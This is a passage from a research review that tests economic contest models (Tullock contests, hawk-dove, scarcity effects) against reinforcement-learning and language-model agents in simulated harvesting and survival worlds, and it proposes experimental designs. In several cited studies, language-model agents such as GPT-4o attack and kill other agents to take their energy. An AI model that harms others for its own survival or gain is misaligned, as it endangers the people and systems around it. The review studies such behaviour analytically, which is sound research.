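A count of shots measures the effort spent on fighting, but not its purpose. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, trained agents in Harvest, a related game in which apples grow back more slowly as a patch empties. An agent lost 1 unit of reward for firing and 50 for being hit. The agents were also linked in a network, and in one version they received extra reward whenever their network neighbours did well.

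In most of the five-agent networks, at least one of the agents with the most neighbours ranked in the top two for firing, while such agents collected the fewest apples. In a house-shaped network, the two best-connected agents scored about 20 on the study's measure of aggressiveness, and the other three scored between 5 and 18. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment, which would make the most aggressive agents by shot count also the most cooperative. In their view, the well-connected agents fire at those who are stripping the patches, which protects apples for their neighbours but means they collect fewer themselves.

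By contrast, in the star network, where one hub is linked to four outer agents, the hub learned to punish in only two of five seeds. In the other three it fired least, the outer agents shot at one another indiscriminately, and the group's total harvest was lower than in any other network. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either result as the effect of the star network.

The case is limited evidence about self-interested agents, because the extra reward gave the well-connected agents a reason to care about others' harvests. The evidence that their shots were punishment is also indirect, since it comes from who fired and who earned what. A more direct check would be to take the beam away from the suspected punishers after training and see whether the patches collapse.

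Shots can also preserve the stock when agents have no concern for others. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents in Harvest eventually learn to use the beam to reduce the number of active harvesters, which lets the apples recover without anyone having to show restraint. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) similarly reports that agents learn to exclude others from part of the resource, and that sustainable harvesting emerges more readily in these "privatized" zones, which is the direction economists had predicted.

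A useful measure of aggression should therefore record, along with beam use, whom an agent hits, whether the victim was about to take the last apples in a patch, and how much the shooter harvested while the victim was away. If the experimenter arranges for the victim's share to go to waste, an agent that attacks for gain should stop, but one that attacks to protect the stock might continue.

### A precedent from trade

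Johanson, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind have already tested another part of textbook economics on trained agents, in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They built a world called Fruit Market, where half the agents harvest apples easily but get eight times as much reward from eating a banana, and the reverse is true for the other half. An agent posts an offer, such as one apple for two bananas, and the program swaps the fruit if a nearby agent has posted a compatible offer. No agent can take another's fruit without trading for it, so the world contains production and exchange but no appropriation. Walking slightly reduces an agent's reward, which gives agents a reason not to produce as much as they can.

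The textbook model of supply and demand predicts that more apple trees will make apples cheaper, and that more banana trees will make apples more expensive and encourage agents to grow more apples. Johanson and colleagues varied the number of each kind of tree from a fifth of the normal density to five times as much. For each setting, they trained a new population of 16 agents for an average of 800 million steps per agent. Prices and production both moved as predicted, though production moved less strongly. With twice as many apple trees, for example, the agents settled on trading three apples for two bananas. The rules of the world didn't force this result, because at every price the agents could offer, trading gave them more reward than eating their own fruit.

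The predictions were much less accurate when the researchers changed the reward for eating apples instead of the number of trees. When apples became more rewarding for everyone, their price rose but agents produced hardly any more of them. When apples became more rewarding only for the agents who bought them, neither price nor production changed. The researchers had expected these buyers to outbid one another, but the buyers did not. Johanson and colleagues call the supply and demand experiments "a partial success".

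This matters for tests of conflict because an experimenter can raise the prize V in model B either by putting more apples in the contested patch or by making each apple there worth more reward. Both changes have the same effect in the formula, but trained agents might respond to one and ignore the other, as they did in Fruit Market. A test that varied the prize in only one way could pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with the contest model.

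Supply and demand theory by itself predicts only which way prices and quantities will move. How far they move depends on the slopes of the two curves, and Johanson and colleagues had no independent knowledge of those. The contest formulas give more precise predictions: under model B, fighting must exactly double when the prize doubles, as long as the agents have effort to spare.

### Numbers against numbers

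Researchers have compared learned behaviour with a predicted number in some other economic models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation of Cournot competition, in which two firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. In equilibrium, each firm produces 3 units. An algorithm called Nash-Q averaged 2.89 units, but it is designed to search for an equilibrium, which makes the match less impressive. Ordinary independent learners, which do not search for an equilibrium, also settled near 3.

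Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, study something closer to a contest. Their agents choose positions along a line on which a resource is spread unevenly. The agents divide the resource at each point by a ratio rule like Tullock's, which gives more weight to nearby agents. The theory predicts that all agents crowd together in the middle until the reach of their influence drops below a threshold, and then spread out. For three agents the predicted threshold is 0.189, and the learners spread out at about 0.169. For six agents the figures are 0.239 and 0.226. Lovett and Fu suggest that the learners stay together slightly below the predicted threshold because they can only choose positions on a coarse grid. This tests the theory's numerical predictions, but the agents compete by moving and cannot attack one another.

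The nearest thing to a direct test is in Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*. Four bidders compete in two pairs, the higher bidder in each pair goes on to a final, and everyone pays what they bid. In the final, each bidder's chance of winning is its share of the two bids, which is the ratio form with m = 1. If the finalists know that they value the prize at v₁ and v₂, the first one's equilibrium bid is

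v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)²

When both values equal V, the equilibrium bid is V/4, as in model B with m = 1 and a = 1. The values ranged from 1 to 1.5, so the equilibrium bids in the final lay between about 0.24 and 0.38. Over ten runs, the learned bids typically differed from the equilibrium bids by 0.001 to 0.007, depending on the learning method and on what the finalists knew about each other.

Learning from reward can therefore lead agents to the amount of effort that a contest model predicts. But these agents had an easy task. They chose their effort by submitting a number, so they didn't have to discover how to attack, and they had no option to produce anything instead. The researchers also rewarded each finalist with the average amount it would win with those bids, instead of drawing a winner, so the agents didn't have to learn from the random results of a draw.

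No published study seems to have used a contest model to predict how much agents will fight and then compared the prediction with the behavior of agents that had to learn both to produce and to attack. Existing tests with such agents check only the direction of a predicted effect, not its size.

Experiments with people suggest that a test of magnitudes could go wrong if the agents learn slowly. In *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, Masiliūnas (2023) had players repeat a Tullock contest. Some played for the whole prize, and others received a share of it equal to their chance of winning. Some also learned after each round what every other choice would have earned them. Average spending matched the equilibrium only when players both received shares and had this extra information. Masiliūnas concludes that much of the usual overspending comes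 from slow learning, because luck and changing opponents hide which choices are good.

Trained agents face the same two sources of noise. A test should therefore run each contest in two versions, one where the winner takes all the apples and one where the apples are divided in proportion to each agent's chance of winning. The models predict the same amount of fighting in both. If the agents match the prediction only when the apples are divided, the mismatch in the winner-take-all version is more likely due to slow learning than to a wrong account of the incentives.

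Small mistakes in effort also reduce an agent's payoff very little, which makes an exact match unlikely. In model A with R = 10 and m = 1, an agent that spends 6 units instead of 5 loses less than 2 percent of its payoff, so it has little to learn from. An experimenter should report how much reward the agents lose by departing from the equilibrium, as Pieroth and colleagues do, as well as how far their effort is from it.

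In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) searched for studies that compare language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests. Teo also argues that a language model can reproduce a game's solution from its training text without working it out from the incentives. A model that bids a quarter of the prize in a textbook contest may only be repeating the textbook answer, so a test would have to disguise the contest, for instance as a choice between picking apples and guarding a path.

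## How scarcity changes the choice

The contest models predict that scarcity can increase fighting, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on which quantity becomes scarce. Researchers who want to see agents fight, however, usually make something scarce because they expect hungry agents to attack more.

### Poorer work or a smaller prize

In model B, two agents keep what they produce and fight over a separate prize. With m = 1, each agent spends V/(4a) on fighting, or 3 of its 10 units of effort when the prize V is 12 and the yield of private work a is 1. If a drought halves the yield, each agent spends 6 units on fighting, because it now loses only half as much output for each unit of effort it takes away from work. If the drought halves the prize instead, fighting falls to 1.5 units. If it halves both, fighting stays at 3.

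| What becomes scarce | Yield a | Prize V | Fighting per agent | Expected payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| Private work | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| The prize | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 6.5 |

The agents in the last row are half as rich as those in the first and fight exactly as much. If an agent only counts apples, halving every harvest doesn't change its choice between fighting and working, because the returns from both are halved. Poverty is a poor predictor of aggression elsewhere in the table too. Agents whose private work now yields less are still better off than agents who have lost half of everything, yet they fight twice as hard.

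In model A, where the agents fight over all they produce, a uniform shortage leaves fighting at 5 units per agent when m = 1 and R = 10. The yield cancels out because when it falls, an agent gives up less output by switching from production to fighting, but the pool shrinks by the same proportion. If the yield halves, the payoff falls from 5 to 2.5.

A shortage of effort works differently. If an experimenter halves the length of an episode, from R = 10 to R = 5, fighting in model A drops from 5 units to 2.5 and remains half of all effort. In model B, fighting stays at 3 units, so its share of effort doubles from 30 to 60 percent. Two researchers could therefore draw different conclusions about the same agents if one counts fighting steps and the other reports them as a share of the episode.

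Economists call the two forces in model B the opportunity cost effect and the rapacity effect. The opportunity cost effect is that fighting becomes relatively more attractive as returns from production fall. The rapacity effect is that fighting becomes more attractive as the prize becomes more valuable. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2021), in *The role of markets on resource conflicts*, cite a study of Colombia by Dube and Vargas that found both effects. Conflict increased when the price of oil rose, because oil was the prize, and decreased when the price of coffee rose, because growing coffee was the alternative to fighting.

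When m is fixed, fighting in model B depends only on the ratio of V to a. A shortage therefore increases fighting only if it reduces the yield of work, a, by a larger proportion than the prize, V. In most apple worlds, the agents harvest the same trees they fight over, so a shortage reduces both, and predicting its effect requires more detail about the world. In Gathering, for example, scarcity raised the value of removing a rival, but only up to a point, according to the earlier calculation.

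### When a smaller prize is worth more

The rapacity effect depends on the assumption that an agent values its last apple as much as its first. This is reasonable for oil or diamonds, which the winner sells at the world market price, but much less reasonable for bread in a famine.

Dickson and colleagues built a model that covers both cases. Agents divide their time between producing one good and taking a share of another, with shares set by the ratio form with m = 1. If they can trade the contested good at a fixed outside price, they want as much money as possible from it, whatever their tastes. For two agents, this gives exactly model B's formula, with V equal to the price times the quantity.

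If there is no market, agents have to use what they seize. Let Q be the total quantity of the contested good and w the value to an agent of one more unit of it, measured in units of what the agent produces. When both agents fight equally hard, one more unit of fighting raises an agent's share by 1/(4f) and so brings in Q/(4f) units of the good, each worth w. Setting this gain equal to the lost production a gives

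f = wQ/(4a)

A shortage lowers Q, but it may also raise w. Suppose a is 1, w starts at 1, and Q falls from 12 to 6. If w doesn't change, fighting falls from 3 units to 1.5, which is the ordinary rapacity effect. If w doubles, fighting stays at 3. If w quadruples because the agents are now close to starving, fighting rises to 6. A shortage of the contested good increases fighting when w, the value of the last unit, rises by a larger factor than Q falls. This can also happen when the good is useful only in combination with another, as land is with labour.

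Adding a local market does not change the model's equilibrium if the same people fight and trade. When the good becomes scarce, each of them expects that buying more of it would push up the price, so they prefer to take the good by force. An observer would see high prices and violence together and might conclude that the prices caused the violence, although the shortage caused both.

The opportunity cost effect can also reverse. If agents badly need the good they produce, a lower yield may make them work more to keep up their supply, which leaves them less time to fight.

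As evidence, Dickson and colleagues cite urban food riots and research on the Rwandan civil war that found more killings in places with less land per person. Both fit the model, but neither separates its mechanism from other possible causes. Less land per person also lowers what a farmer can earn by working, so the Rwandan pattern could come from the opportunity cost effect instead.

For artificial agents, the value w depends on how the designer sets up the reward. An agent that receives one unit of reward per apple values every apple equally. An agent that has to eat to stay in the game values food more as its store runs down. The same shortage could therefore make the first agent fight less and the second fight more, even in environments that look identical.

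### People with and without a chance to produce

If the opportunity cost effect holds for people, giving them a way to produce should make them fight less. *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of a Leiden dissertation, tested this with pairs of one attacker and one defender. Each player received 20 units per round. An attacker who outspent the defender took everything the defender had left, and otherwise both kept what they had not spent. The higher spender always won, so decisiveness was at its maximum.

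In one version, 62 pairs could only fight or keep their units. In the other, 59 pairs could also invest in production, and a player who invested at least a threshold amount received 30 units. The threshold was randomly set at 9 or 17 units. Every player kept the same partner for all 60 rounds.

Players who could produce spent about 3.5 fewer units per round on conflict. In rounds where they spent anything on conflict, their average spending fell from 54 to 38 percent of their 20 units. They still entered conflict about as often as before. Attackers won 27 percent of rounds, compared with 30 percent without production, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

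Attackers spent less with production than without it, which fits the opportunity cost effect, but the drop was much larger than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, they should have spent 5.0 units without production and 4.9 with it, but they spent about 7.9 and 4.5. Overspending is common in laboratory contests, and nearly all of the drop came from its disappearance rather than from the change in incentives that the theory describes.

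The predicted change is so small partly because production also made the victims richer. A successful attacker took the defender's production income along with the unspent units, so adding production strengthened both the rapacity effect and the opportunity cost effect. It also widened attackers' earnings lead over defenders from 8.4 to 15.4 units per round, because defenders had to keep spending on protection and reached the production threshold less often.

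In the model of Reddmann and colleagues, the effect of production on attacks depends on how many resources it uses. If it uses few, attackers lose interest in attacking. If it uses many, a defender doesn't have enough for both production and a full defence, so it becomes an attractive target and attacks are more frequent than they would be without production. The experiment tested only the second case. The theory predicted that adding production would raise the share of rounds with attacks from 60 to 67 percent. The share instead fell from 69 percent to about 61, but the change was not statistically significant.

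### Trained agents that emptied the orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), the agents rather than the experimenters created the shortage. Twelve trained agents harvested apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby. A patch they stripped bare stayed bare until the 1,000-step episode ended. As in Gathering, each agent could fire a beam, which here removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

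For roughly the first 900 episodes of training, apples were plentiful and the agents learned not to use the beam. Then they became so efficient at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they began to use the beam to tag one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and removing a rival saved an apple that the tagger could then pick. Later they also tagged one another when apples were more abundant. The stock recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time.

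The early tagging fits the opportunity cost effect, because the orchard was almost empty and agents would have earned very little in the steps they spent aiming. But agents both harvested apples and fought over them, so scarcity reduced the yield from harvesting and the prize for fighting together, and the study can't separate the two effects. Scarcity alone also can't explain why tagging later kept increasing while apples became more plentiful. By episode 3,000, an agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, however many of the others tagged.

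Scarcity in this world also changed as the agents trained. An agent in episode 3,000 had played more and was probably a better shot than in episode 900. To isolate the effect of scarcity, a researcher could stop the training at several points, place the agents in worlds with a fixed number of apples, and compare how often they fire.

### Language-model agents short of food or work

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran eight language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents that gather food. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the map. Moving used 2 units, standing still used 1, and an agent that ran out of energy died. An agent could share its energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy.

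GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked. These figures are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five.

With no food to gather, agents gave up no production by attacking. The opportunity cost effect was therefore at its strongest, and any agent seeking more energy had a reason to attack. Five of the eight models did not attack, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 percent of trials. The test had no matching version with food on the map, so we cannot tell how much the shortage contributed. In a larger simulation where food did grow back, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally.

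By contrast, Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the pressure in steps. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a grid with a constant supply of food. Each agent consumed 2 to 7 units of food per turn, depending on the game, and died if it ran out. Raising this upkeep made surplus food scarcer.

The number of attacks fell as upkeep rose, from 76 and 85 in two games at the lowest level to 19 at the highest, largely because the agents took fewer actions overall. At the highest upkeep nearly all of them were dead after 20 turns, while the games at the lowest upkeep lasted the full 60, and the total number of actions fell from 648 to 201. As a share of all actions, attacks fell much less, from about 12 percent to about 9 percent.

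Models A and B would predict a roughly constant aggression rate, because an agent owes the upkeep whether it fights or works, so the upkeep doesn't change which option is better. But the evidence for a constant rate is thin, because Pasichnyk played only one such game at each upkeep above the lowest. The evidence for the study's main finding, a peak of 29 trades at an upkeep of 5 compared with 8 to 16 at the other levels, is thin for the same reason.

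Food was short even in the mildest of these games. Eight food sites each produced 3 units per turn, or 24 in total, while 16 agents with an upkeep of 2 needed 32. The comparison is therefore between different degrees of shortage. Pasichnyk had earlier tried upkeeps from 0 to 15, but the number of food sites also varied between those games, so they do not isolate the effect of upkeep. Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents competed to reproduce, and saw no attacks. That game also had a smaller grid, new actions and different rules, so the absence of attacks could have several causes.

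In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), the scarce resource was work. Five agents running on small open models spent energy on every token they generated and earned energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation offered as jobs. Agents that solved the same job split the reward. Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6 and ran five 30-round games at each setting.

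When jobs were scarcer, agents chose the same job more often. These collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per game when each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, and from 8.6 to 10.0 when the goal was to maximise the group's energy. They are a form of overuse, not attacks. The rise does not show that the agents became more competitive, because collisions would also increase if agents chose at random. Over 30 rounds, three agents choosing at random would collide about 7 times with 12 jobs and about 13 times with 6. The three smallest agents kept going in every selfish game despite the shortage.

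Agents could not attack in the version with fewer jobs. Hansen and colleagues tested sabotage separately, with the full 12 jobs. An agent could use 10 units of energy and its turn to make one job worthless to everybody. Only one agent ever did this, four times across all the games. Self-interest is enough to explain why sabotage was so rare, because a saboteur gave up a chance to earn hundreds of units and gained nothing from its rivals' losses, which means there was no prize in the sense of model B.

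In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) varied material threat independently of other threats. They divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups and inserted statements into what the agents perceived and remembered. Some statements described the other group as a threat to the agent's safety and resources, others as a threat to the values and traditions of the agent's own group. Agents received one kind of threat, both or neither, with ten runs of three simulated days for each of the four combinations.

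Material threat increased the hourly rate of hostile actions about twice as much as symbolic threat did (model coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). Adding symbolic threat to material threat made almost no difference. Hostility fell after friendly contact between the groups, even though the threatening statements continued.

The agents had a persistent message that they were under threat, but nothing in the town became scarce. The message combined threats to resources and to physical safety. The hostile actions included shouting down a meeting, which earns nothing. The experiment shows that the model responds to being told of a threat, and more strongly to a material one. It provides little evidence about how agents weigh attacking against working.

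### Running out for good

Upkeep can be ignored in the contest models only while the agents stay in the game. If an agent can run out of food and never return, the same average gain may be worth pursuing when its store is full but not when it is empty, or vice versa.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out how such an agent should behave. Its rewards go into a budget, and the game ends for it when the budget reaches zero. The agent aims only to maximise its expected total reward, but ending at zero changes its attitude to risk in two ways. An agent whose budget runs out loses everything it could have earned later, which makes it cautious. But it can never lose more than it has, and this limited liability makes gambles more attractive.

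An agent's choice depends on its budget and the time it has left. An agent with a large budget picks the option with the best average result. If its budget is small, it picks the option most likely to let it survive when it has a long future ahead, and gambles when it has little time left.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a certain gain of 1 and a fair coin flip that wins or loses 10. Although the theory has a single agent and no attack option, the coin flip can stand for an attack and the certain gain for a round of work. An agent with plenty of food should work, because the coin flip gains nothing on average. An agent with 2 units of food in the last round should attack, because it wins 10 half of the time and loses only its 2 units the other half, for an average gain of 4.

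Now suppose N more rounds follow, and the agent will work in all of them if it survives. Working now is worth 1 + N. Attacking is worth 4 + N/2, because half of the time the agent loses its future income along with its food. Attacking is better only if fewer than six rounds remain. The agent should therefore work early on and attack near the end, even though it is equally poor in both cases and the prize and the yield of work are the same. An agent that heavily discounts future rewards should behave as if few rounds always remained.

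This argument assumes that work is the safe choice, which is not always true. If an agent has 4 units of food and each round gains 1 from work but loses 3, it will be dead after two rounds. An attack may then be its best chance of survival, even if the odds are poor. The two agents on the map without food were in this position, as were, on average, the agents in Pasichnyk's games with a constant food supply. A shortage should therefore make poor agents cautious if they can still survive by working, but more willing to risk an attack if they can't.

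Limited liability also weakens punishment. A larger penalty for a failed attack has no effect on an agent that is nearly ruined, because it has little left to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer can steer such an agent only by making some alternative more rewarding, and that this is guaranteed to work only if the alternative cannot lead to the unwanted outcome.

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) derives a related result: an agent that maximises its average reward but can fall into an irreversible catastrophe will show loss aversion and other patterns from prospect theory, the standard psychological account of how people treat gains and losses. If a language-model agent close to ruin weighs losses as people do, this may therefore be the best response to its situation, and not necessarily something it copied from human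 text.

Testing this account would require data on attacks broken down by both remaining energy and remaining time, which none of the studies with language-model agents reports. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin problem to several language models, but they present the results as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

### Which effect the results fit

The studies made different things scarce, and in some of them the scarcity could not have affected attacks at all.

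| Study | What became scarce | Could agents attack? | Closest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddmann and colleagues | The chance to produce | Yes | Opportunity cost, with a larger prize as well |
| *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* | Apples, as both work and prize | Yes | Opportunity cost at first, then unclear |
| Masumori and Ikegami | All food that agents could gather | Yes | Opportunity cost or survival, in three of eight models |
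| Pasichnyk | Food left after upkeep | Yes | Neither, since attacks per action changed little |
| Hansen and colleagues | Jobs | No | None, since collisions are overuse |
| Abdurahman and colleagues | Nothing, only statements about threats | Yes | None |

No study in the table varied the size of the prize while holding the yield of work constant, so none isolates the rapacity effect.

The results with language models also depend heavily on wording. In a second version of the no-food test, Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. The attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent for GPT-4o and from 50 percent to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 50 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents' energy and what they could gain or lose were the same as before, so a contest model would predict no change. If each rate comes from six trials,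 a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, so even this result needs repeating. The original prompt also listed killing other agents for their energy as an available action, although Masumori and Ikegami report similar behaviour with milder wording.

The choice of model matters at least as much. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 had suppressed all hostility in preliminary tests. Yet on Masumori and Ikegami's map without food, GPT-4o was the most violent model, while the two Claude models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked dozens of times in Pasichnyk's games. The studies used different model versions and worlds, but their results are still a reason not to treat an attack rate as a fixed trait of a model or a measure of scarcity's effect.

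An experiment could test whether agents respond to incentives or to wording. The experimenter would build model B into a world and halve the yield, the prize, or both, keeping the rest of the prompt the same and using several models as agents. If the agents respond to incentives, fighting should rise from 3 units to 6 when only the yield is halved, fall to 1.5 when only the prize is halved, and stay at 3 when both are halved. If they respond merely to the idea of shortage, fighting should rise in all three cases.

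## The cost of attacking and the option of a deal

In the contest models, the only downside of fighting is the work an agent gives up to do it. The designer of a simulated world can also penalize each attack directly, make a hit do more harm, or let the fight ruin some of the apples. People call all of these the cost of conflict, but they have different effects.

### Price, damage and destruction

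Suppose each unit of fighting uses up k units of effort instead of one. (This k is a price and has nothing to do with the k in the difference form.) Agent 1's expected payoff in model B becomes

U₁ = p₁V + a(R − kf₁)

When both agents fight equally hard, one more unit of fighting is still worth mV/(4f), but it now costs ak in lost production. Setting the two equal gives

f = mV/(4ak)

or V/(4ak) when m = 1. Doubling k therefore halves the number of attacks. Total spending on them, kf, stays at V/(4a), because the price cancels out. With V = 12 and a = 1, each agent makes 3 attacks at a price of 1, or 1.5 attacks at a price of 2, and gives up 3 units of work either way. The chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two efforts, so when both agents can afford half as many attacks, each attack counts for twice as much. The same happens in model A, where kf = mR/(1 + m). An experimenter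 who counts shots would report that dearer ammunition halved aggression, while one who adds up what the agents gave up in order to shoot would find no change.

This result depends on the ratio form. In the earlier example of the difference form, peace was an equilibrium for prizes up to 100 when each unit of fighting cost one unit of the prize. Doubling that cost raises the limit to 200. With a prize of 150, two agents would fight at the lower cost but have no reason to start fighting at the higher one.

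In model B, let D be the harm a loser suffers on top of missing the prize, such as time out of play. Each agent fights both to win V and to avoid D, so the stakes are V + D and each puts m(V + D)/(4ak) units into fighting. This agrees with Gathering, where agents shot more when removal lasted longer. If fighting instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, the stakes shrink to (1 − d)V. The table uses V = 12, a = 1, m = 1 and R = 10.

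| Change to model B | Attacks per agent | Effort spent on them | Expected payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Price per attack rises from 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 13 |
| The loser suffers damage of 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Fighting destroys a third of the prize | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Destruction can also make peace possible under the ratio form. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival gets all that is left of the prize. If the fight destroys at least half of the prize, the attacker gets no more than the half it would have had by sharing, so neither agent gains by attacking first.

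### When a peaceful agent is safe

Greater damage discourages fighting if an agent can escape it by giving way. The hawk-dove game describes this situation. Two agents meet over a prize V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats as soon as the other agent fights. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves share it. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, which is worth (V − C)/2 on average. If a share h of the agents are hawks, the average payoffs are

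hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

dove: (1 − h)V/2

When C is larger than V, the two are equal at

h = V/C

Doves would do better than hawks if there were more hawks than this, and worse if there were fewer. With V = 50 and C = 100, half the agents fight. If the harm from injury doubles, to C = 200, a quarter of them fight, and the share of meetings between two hawks falls from 25 to about 6 percent. When C is no larger than V, every agent fights.

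In model B, a loser suffers the damage even if it never fought, so an agent fights partly to protect itself. By contrast, a dove in the hawk-dove game avoids injury. To predict whether more dangerous weapons will lead to more or fewer attacks, an experimenter therefore has to know whether a peaceful agent is safe. In Gathering, an agent that never shoots can still get hit.

Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, had students play a version of the hawk-dove game in which the prize was 50 points and the loser of a fight lost 100. Before each round, players could pay 75, 25 or 10 points, depending on their group, to raise their chance of winning a fight from 50 to 75 percent against a partner who had not paid. The students believed they were playing one another, but a computer program played the partners.

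In the experiment that compared the two lower prices, students bought the advantage in roughly 31 percent of rounds when it cost 25 points and 72 percent when it cost 10. They therefore spent about 8 and 7 points per round, so spending hardly changed, as in model B. This may be a coincidence, because the students could only choose whether to buy the advantage, not how hard to fight. Spending probably did fall at 75 points, where the advantage cost more than the prize was worth and the odds of buying it were a tenth of those at 25 points.

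Benard and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether aggression deters. When the price of escalation was 75, students challenged partners who had challenged them before in 46 percent of rounds and partners who had given way in 58 percent. At a price of 25, they treated both kinds of partner about the same. At 10, the rates were 70 and 85 percent, and the gap returned mainly because the low price made students more willing to challenge partners who had given way. The researchers had expected cheap escalation to provoke retaliation, but they found none at any price. At the two higher prices, a player who cared only about points would never have challenged a partner who was certain to fight, with or without the paid advantage. Students did so about half the time or more, so even where aggression deterred them, the effect was much weaker than the payoffs would justify.

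### Weaker weapons in a large simulated world

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that evolve, rather than agents that learn from reward or run on language models. Each agent has a small neural network, gathers water, energy and biomass, and passes a slightly altered copy of its network to its offspring. An agent can attack whatever is in front of it, and if the victim dies, the attacker can eat what the victim was carrying.

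At full strength, an attack took 10 health points, the most an agent could have, so it always killed the victim. Bejjani and colleagues also ran worlds where an attack took 5 points or 2.5, with four runs of up to two million steps for each strength. Halving the strength to 5 points considerably reduced the number of attacks per agent and the number of deaths per attack. Populations grew larger, and agents spent more of their actions moving and eating. Halving it again had much less effect.

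This experiment varied the damage an attack did but kept its cost to the attacker fixed. Weaker attacks made a kill cost more, because a healthy victim took two or four attacks to kill. Agents attacked less often as a result, whereas the constant-spending result from model B would predict as many attacks as before and fewer kills. One likely reason is that an attack earns nothing unless the victim dies. A wounded agent could walk away and recover, and the attackers had no memory to help them follow up.

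Bejjani and colleagues made victims more fragile by having agents start life with 1 health point instead of 5 and heal more slowly. This did not bring the attacks back, and the agents attacked less often. The researchers suggest that weak newborns had to concentrate on finding food.

### Agents that gave way or paid

In earlier work, trained agents had found ways to avoid damaging fights. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024), six agents met in random pairs and each chose hawk or dove. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove got −2. Each agent saw only which opponent it was facing.

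Under the hawk-dove calculation, agents that could not tell one another apart would each fight 38 percent of the time. About 15 percent of meetings would then end in a clash, and each agent would lose 0.8 per meeting on average. The trained agents did better by using the opponent's identity. In each pair, one agent learned to play hawk and the other to give way, so there were few clashes and the average payoff was close to 1.5. All the agents were equally strong, yet the 300 populations settled on 248 different rankings, which suggests that rank was largely an accident of training. When the researchers replaced the opponent's identity with random noise, the rankings became weaker.

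The arrangement is peaceful but unfair. An agent that always gives way gets −2 per meeting, less than it would in the mixture. It cannot do better alone, because its opponent keeps playing hawk and both lose 10 if it challenges. The rankings also passed to new agents, as four untrained agents learned most of the old ranking among themselves when placed with just two experienced ones.

In another simulated world, an agent seems to have given up food to avoid conflict. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes four agents that gathered fruit and greens by day and waited around a campfire at night. An agent got a reward of 1 for each step in which it ate both foods and 0.1 if it ate only one. The agents could not attack or steal from another agent's store, but they could put food on the ground, and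 most learned to swap it that way.

In one of the five main trials, two agents had fruit and only one had greens to spare. The agent with the greens would drop some as it approached one of the fruit holders. The other fruit holder would go to collect them, leaving the agent with the greens free to trade with the one it had approached. To test whether this was a coincidence, Garbus and Pollack took control of the agent with the greens and made it drop nothing. The other fruit holder then moved into the squares the traders needed and took an offered fruit before the trade could go through.

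The payment was small compared with the gain from trading, because half a unit of food adds at most 0.5 to an agent's reward if the agent eats it alone, while swapping it for the other food adds about 4.5. Garbus and Pollack compare the behaviour to tolerated theft, the idea from anthropology that an animal with plenty of food lets others take some because it would lose more by defending it. The pattern appeared again in three of ten further trials with unequal amounts of the two foods.

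### The bargaining range

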